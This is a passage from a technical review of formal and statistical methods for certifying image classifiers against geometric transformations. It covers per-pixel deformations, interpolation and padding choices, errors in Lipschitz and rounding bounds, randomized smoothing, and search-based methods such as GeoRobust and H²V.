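*Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds on 3DCertify but uses a different linear bound for the maximum. Its PointNet tests moved every point independently by up to 0.005. This range was too small to separate the two methods, so the networks with 16 and 256 points had the same certified rates under both. Statistical alternatives include *3DeformRS* (2022), for deformed point clouds, and *COMMIT* (2024), for systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner. COMMIT only has to run the transformation,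 so it doesn't need a formula for it.

### Displacing every pixel separately

An image can also deform freely, with each pixel moving a little in its own direction. Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) certify networks against such deformations in *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*. The parameters are a horizontal and a vertical displacement for every pixel, or 1,568 numbers for an MNIST image. Parameter splitting is infeasible because halving every range would produce $2^{1568}$ pieces.

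Two limits keep the deformed image recognisable. No pixel may take its value from a point more than δ away, and the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most γ in each direction. With γ = 0, all pixels shift by the same amount. With δ = 0.4 and γ = 0.03, the limits also allow every rotation of an MNIST image by up to about 1.6°.

If γ is unlimited, the pixels are independent of one another. A box of pixel intervals, so loose for rotations, is then exactly the reachable set of a greyscale image. Ruoss and colleagues compute the intervals exactly as well. If $v$ and $w$ are the coordinates of the source point in an interpolation cell, the pixel value has the form

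$$A+Bv+Cw+Dvw.$$

Within a cell, the interpolated pixel value is linear along any horizontal or vertical line, so its largest and smallest values on a rectangle are at the corners. If δ limits each coordinate separately, the source point can lie anywhere in a square. The cell borders cut this square into a few rectangles, and it is enough to check their corners. If δ limits the straight-line distance instead, the region is a disc, and the extreme values on its edge come from the roots of a polynomial of degree four.

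A finite γ links neighbouring pixels, which intervals can't express. The certifier therefore bounds each pixel's value with a lower and an upper plane that depend on that pixel's own displacement. A linear program fits each plane to the same corners. The fit needs no Lipschitz correction, because the difference between the pixel value and a plane has the same form as above and is also smallest at a corner.

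A small example shows why both the planes and the limit on neighbours are necessary. For a toy network with two pixels, the margin is at least $x_1-x_0-0.125$. With δ = 0.5, $x_0$ lies in [0, 0.25] and $x_1$ in [0.25, 0.75], so intervals give a lower limit of −0.125. Let $v$ and $w$ now be the horizontal displacements of $x_0$ and $x_1$. The planes are $x_0\le0.125+0.25v$ and $x_1\ge0.5+0.5w$, and substituting them gives

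$$\text{margin}\ge0.25+0.5w-0.25v.$$

If $v$ and $w$ can take any values between −0.5 and 0.5, the minimum is still −0.125. Requiring them to differ by at most γ = 0.25 raises the minimum to 0.0625, and the proof succeeds.

For rotations, DeepPoly can find such a minimum by picking one end of the range of each parameter. Here it has to solve a linear program that includes the conditions on all neighbouring pixels. A mixed-integer verifier can add the same conditions directly to its own constraints. Ruoss and colleagues tested both on 100 images with an MNIST network trained on adversarial noise, giving the mixed-integer verifier five minutes per image:

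| δ | γ | DeepPoly | Mixed-integer verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | unlimited | 51% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 78% | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.001 | 92% | 98% |
| 0.4 | unlimited | 6% | 89% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 40% | 91% |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 77% | 99% |
| 0.5 | unlimited | 0% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 7% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 35% | 89% |

At δ = 0.4 with unlimited γ, the mixed-integer verifier certifies 89% and DeepPoly only 6%. The input set is exact in this case, so the whole difference comes from DeepPoly's relaxation of the network.

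The rows with γ = 0.001 cover almost pure shifts, because displacements at opposite edges of an MNIST image can differ by at most 0.027 pixels. For shifts alone, a method with two parameters can certify much larger shifts, as DeepG did for shifts of up to two pixels on a different MNIST network.

The conditions on neighbours also increase the running time. On a CIFAR-10 residual network with 108,000 neurons and δ = 0.4, limiting γ to 0.1 raised DeepPoly's rate from 72% to 76% and its average time per image from 77 to 394 seconds. The mixed-integer verifier's rate rose from 87% to 89%, and its time from 446 to 1,168 seconds.

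## What a certificate covers and where it can fail

A geometric certificate is a proof that the network assigns the correct class to every image that a specific transformation program can produce from one stored image, over a given range of parameters. The proof does not directly apply to images rotated by a different program or captured by physically turning a camera.

### The program that transforms the image

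Cohen and colleagues certify transformations with bilinear interpolation, which they call the most common rule. Their certificates do not cover other interpolation rules, which produce different images. For example, if a source point lies 0.3 columns to the right of a single white pixel on a black background, bilinear interpolation gives the output pixel a value of 0.70, rounding to the nearest pixel gives 1, and a widely used cubic rule gives 0.82.

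A certificate also depends on the centre of rotation. Cohen and colleagues' printed formula rotates an image $n$ pixels wide about the coordinate $n/2$. But the pixels are numbered from 1 to $n$, so their midpoint is $(n+1)/2$, and the formula's centre is half a pixel off along each axis. For a rotation of 30°, this shifts the whole picture by about 0.37 pixels compared with a rotation about its true centre. The code may not have this offset, but anyone relying on a certificate should check that both programs use the same centre.

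Some source points fall outside the original image, and a padding rule has to supply their values. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* compares five rules for a camera that turns sideways, using CIFAR-10:

| Padding | What fills the missing area | Certified, 0 to 2.5° | Certified, 0 to 5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black pixels | 34% | 7% |
| Grey | Grey pixels | 33% | 7% |
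| Replicated | Copies of the nearest border pixel | 42% | 8% |
| Reflected | A mirror image of the picture | 42% | 9% |
| Wrapped | The opposite side of the picture | 35% | 7% |

Wrapping barely improves on black padding, even though it fills the border with image content. It usually leaves a visible seam, while replication and reflection continue the picture smoothly, so padding may help by avoiding a sharp edge. Durand and colleagues conclude more broadly that padding made from image content works better than a stark border, which makes the picture unlike the training images.

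Black padding is standard in benchmarks and matches how researchers usually augment MNIST and CIFAR-10 during training. On traffic signs, Durand and colleagues found that using reflection padding instead didn't change the results, so black borders can't explain the certified rate of zero there.

None of the five rules reproduces what a camera would see, because a turning camera brings new scenery into view. If a wider photograph is available, the certifier could transform it and crop the result, which would avoid padding for small movements.

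### Real cameras and new images

Even without missing pixels, interpolation only approximates what a camera would record. For example, a white line on a black runway might be a quarter of a pixel wide and lie in the middle of a pixel. An ideal sensor averages the light over the pixel and records 0.25. If the camera moves so that the line shifts by a quarter of a pixel, the line stays inside the same pixel and the sensor still records 0.25. Bilinear interpolation computes the shift from the recorded image, which doesn't show where in the pixel the line was, so it gives that pixel 0.19 and its neighbour 0.06.

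This could affect the runway classifier that Durand and colleagues certified. They reduced its images to 32×32 pixels before applying the camera motion. A real system would photograph the scene from the new position and then reduce the photograph, which can give slightly different pixel values. The certificate also depends on the homography's assumptions, such as a flat scene.

Exposure, sensor noise and motion blur also change real photographs. A certifier can include some of these effects by adding brightness and contrast parameters or a small interval around each original pixel, but only if the user chooses suitable ranges. Snow or glare on the lens would need a separate model.

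The task may also be simpler than the one in the final application. The runway classifier only reports whether a runway is visible, to help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. Cohen and colleagues want to verify networks that locate the runway, and name object detection as their next step.

Each proof covers only one image, so a certified rate of 65% on 100 test images doesn't guarantee anything about a new image. If those 100 images are a random sample, the rate for similar images is probably between about 55% and 74%.

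A system could instead certify each new photograph as it arrives. The true class would be unknown, so the certificate could prove only that the network's answer stays the same, not that the answer is right. Super-DeepG takes 1.90 seconds per small CIFAR-10 image, which would also be too slow for video.

### Errors in the bounds

A mistake in a formula can invalidate the proof without any visible sign. The Lipschitz correction is especially vulnerable because a constant that is too small can leave a bounding line on the wrong side of the pixel curve.

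When Durand and colleagues rebuilt the piecewise linear method (PWL), they added half-pixel corrections to the gradients and included parameter values that the original code had skipped in its search for the steepest slope. Skipping values can make the code underestimate that slope. For example, in a flat rotation from 0 to 90°, the source point of output pixel (10, 10) has a vertical speed of 10 pixels per radian at both ends of the range but 14.1 at 45°. A program that checks only the ends would underestimate the maximum speed by 29%, but by only 0.14% over a 6° range centred on 45°. Durand and colleagues don't list the values that the old code skipped, so the actual errors may have been larger or smaller.

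Their errata of 23 April 2026 add the missing slope of the fitted line and a missing pixel term in the bilinear interpolation. It is unclear from the errata whether the pixel term was missing from the pixel value or only from its gradient. If it was missing from the value, the program was bounding the wrong image.

The stopping rule is another possible source of error. In Batten and colleagues' pseudocode, the search returns the largest violation it has sampled, without adding the tolerance. A line shifted by only that amount could still be too high by up to the tolerance, which was 0.01 in one of their experiments. They describe the pseudocode as simplified, so the actual program may add the tolerance.

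Durand and colleagues do add the tolerance to the largest sampled violation, but they also limit the search to 5,000 steps. If the search reaches that limit, this sum is no longer enough, and the program has to use the largest upper bound among the remaining intervals. They don't say which of the two the program uses. Their flat rotations needed at most 90.5 steps on average, so the search may never have reached the limit.

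It is unknown whether any published certificate is false because of these errors. Durand and colleagues don't report one, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the original PWL experiments with the corrected code. Super-DeepG reuses PWL's Lipschitz code, but its paper doesn't state which version. The paper is dated 28 April 2026, five days after the last correction.

DeepG's results give some independent support to Super-DeepG's. DeepG computes its slopes with separate code, and both programs certified every correctly classified MNIST image for rotations of up to 30°. But DeepG has no counterpart to Super-DeepG's extra certificates for scaling on CIFAR-10 or to its TinyImageNet results.

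An unsound line also doesn't necessarily make a certificate false. The network may still classify every transformed image correctly, with a large enough margin that a slightly wider set would have passed too. Rerunning the corrected code on the same images would show which ones can still be certified. If one can't, finding a misclassified transformed version of it within the certified range would show that the old certificate was false.

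Testing can catch many such mistakes earlier. Durand and colleagues compared their slope formulas with densely sampled pixel curves, but testing only the curve's slope can't reveal that the fitted line's slope is missing. A more direct test is to sample the curve densely after the final shift and check that every sample lies within the bounds. A single sample outside them would prove the bounds unsound, though passing the test would not prove them sound.

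### Rounding

Even correct formulas can give an unsound result, because a computer rounds almost every number it calculates. With 32-bit numbers, an addition whose result lies between 1 and 2 can be off by 0.00000006. If a program adds 784 terms and every partial sum lies in that range, the total error could reach about 0.00005. A computed margin of 0.00001 would then be too small to rely on, since the true margin might be negative.

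The standard remedy for rounding error is to round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the computed interval always contains the exact one. This makes the intervals slightly wider and usually slows the calculation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) presents GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that is sound despite rounding and can handle networks with up to about a million neurons. The paper lists geometric robustness among GPUPoly's possible uses.

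GPUPoly protects against rounding errors only in the second step of certification. If a program has already rounded a pixel's upper line down, even a verifier that makes no rounding errors would receive a set that is slightly too small. The papers on PWL, Super-DeepG and homographies don't mention any protection against rounding. Moving each line outwards by slightly more than the largest possible rounding error would be enough to protect the pixel bounds. The existing tolerance can't always cover this error, because the true violation may already be as large as the tolerance.

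Exact verifiers have a similar weakness. Mixed-integer solvers usually accept solutions that violate a constraint by a tiny amount, so a method that is exact in theory can return inexact numbers. This is unlikely to affect certificates with a comfortable margin, and papers could help readers judge the risk by reporting the smallest margin they accepted.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a new classifier that is easier to analyse. The new classifier transforms its input many times with random parameters, runs the network on each result and returns the most frequent class. Suppose the random parameter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the network returns the correct class with probability at least $p>\tfrac12$. If two transformations in a row simply add their parameters, as brightness changes do without clipping, the smoothed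 classifier keeps its answer for every change smaller than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Rotations need an extra correction, because interpolating twice blurs the image more than interpolating once.

The guarantee is statistical because the certifier has to estimate $p$. If all $n$ runs of the network return the correct class, the certifier can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. This proves robustness up to 1.5σ with 100 runs and up to 3.2σ with 10,000.

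Randomized smoothing works with networks of any design and size because it only has to run them. But its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier, which has to run the network many times for each prediction. Batten et al. and Cohen et al. set smoothing aside because they want deterministic guarantees.

### Searching for the worst transformation

GeoRobust keeps the original network and needs only its outputs. In *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) treat the margin as a function of the transformation parameters and search for its minimum. GeoRobust evaluates the margin at the centre of the parameter box, cuts promising boxes into thirds, and repeats this with the new centres. It selects several boxes at once so that a GPU can evaluate them together.

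GeoRobust can handle far larger networks than bound propagation can handle precisely. For rotations of up to 20° combined with scaling of up to 10% and shifts of up to 22.4 pixels, it needed an average of 1,295 evaluations and 4.5 seconds per image on a ResNet50 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A grid search needed 100,000 evaluations and 251 seconds, and both methods gave a verified accuracy of 46%. Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers, including one with 300 million parameters.

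They also compared GeoRobust with other methods on CIFAR-10. TSS is a smoothing method, and the last column gives the share of images for which a grid search found no error:

| Transformation | DeepG | TSS | GeoRobust | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±10° | 62.5% | 70.6% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Rotation ±30° | 10.6% | 63.6% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Scaling ±30% | 0.0% | 58.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% |

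GeoRobust and TSS used the same trained networks, but TSS certifies smoothed versions of them. Wang and colleagues copied DeepG's figures from earlier work, so those figures probably refer to different networks. GeoRobust took 0.72 seconds per image.

The difficulty is deciding when the search has proved anything. Let $\ell(c)$ be the margin at the centre of the best box found so far, $\hat K$ the steepest slope between points already evaluated, and $\bar\sigma$ the distance from the centre of that box to its corners, added up over the parameters. GeoRobust counts an image as verified if

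$$\ell(c)-\hat K\,\bar\sigma>0.$$

But $\hat K$ is only the steepest slope the program measured. Suppose the parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.5 except within 0.05 of 0.3, where it falls linearly to −0.2 at 0.3 and then rises linearly back to 0.5. The first three evaluations, at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, all return 0.5. The measured slope is therefore zero, so the estimated minimum is 0.5 and the image would pass, although the network misclassifies it at 0.3. Using the true Lipschitz constant, 14, would have given a lower bound of about −1.8.

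The formula also uses only the box with the best result so far. Wang and colleagues state the condition that this box must contain the true minimum, but the program cannot check it. A sound version would need a valid Lipschitz constant and would have to compute the lower limit for every box.

Wang and colleagues say the method has provable guarantees, and they prove that the search eventually finds the minimum margin if the network is Lipschitz continuous. After $T$ rounds with $n$ parameters, the best margin found is within $K(T+1)^{-1/n}$ of the minimum, where $K$ is the true Lipschitz constant for parameters rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For four parameters and the 150-round limit used on ImageNet, this bound is 0.29$K$. Since $K$ is unknown, the user can't tell from the theorem whether the search has run long enough.

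Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2025) acknowledge in *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* that their own method, H²V, has the same kind of problem and, like current methods, could theoretically settle on a local minimum and return an incorrect result. H²V runs a space-filling curve through the parameter box, which turns a search over several parameters into a search along one line, and then estimates from its evaluations how fast the margin can change along that line. Cohen and colleagues classify H²V as unsound. They don't discuss GeoRobust, but the same judgement should apply to GeoRobust's lower limit.

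GeoRobust's results may still be correct. In the published comparisons, its verified accuracy never exceeds the accuracy found by grid search. It is best treated as a very efficient test that can find real errors in networks too large for a proof. Passing the test is strong evidence that the network is robust on that image, but it is not a certificate in the sense used for DeepG.

### Named features and learned ones

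A certifier can also verify a range of changes to a visual feature, such as how colourful an image is. VeeP, introduced by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022) in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, covers the range in steps. It verifies each step with GPUPoly and uses the results of earlier steps to predict how large the next can be. With a limit of 90 minutes, VeeP covered an average of at least 96% of the largest range it could have certified and took 29 minutes, while equal steps covered 73% and took 62 minutes. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen tested brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness, all of which have explicit formulas. The same strategy could probably reduce the number of pieces needed for rotations.

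Learned features are used for changes that have no convenient formula. A generative network turns a short list of numbers into an image, and changing one of them might add snow or turn a face. As in the competition benchmark that imitates shearing, the certifier bounds the generator and the classifier together, so the proof again covers only images that the generator can produce. A change in the numbers may also not correspond to a known angle, and it may alter the lighting along with the pose.

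In a related method, Hanspal and Lomuscio attach an encoding network for complex three-dimensional changes and verify the classifier in the resulting feature space. Durand and colleagues call this method very efficient, but object that it modifies the network and doesn't use exact formulas where these exist. When a camera turns in front of a road sign, for example, the homography gives the angle a precise meaning, whereas one would first have to establish the meaning of a learned feature by experiment.
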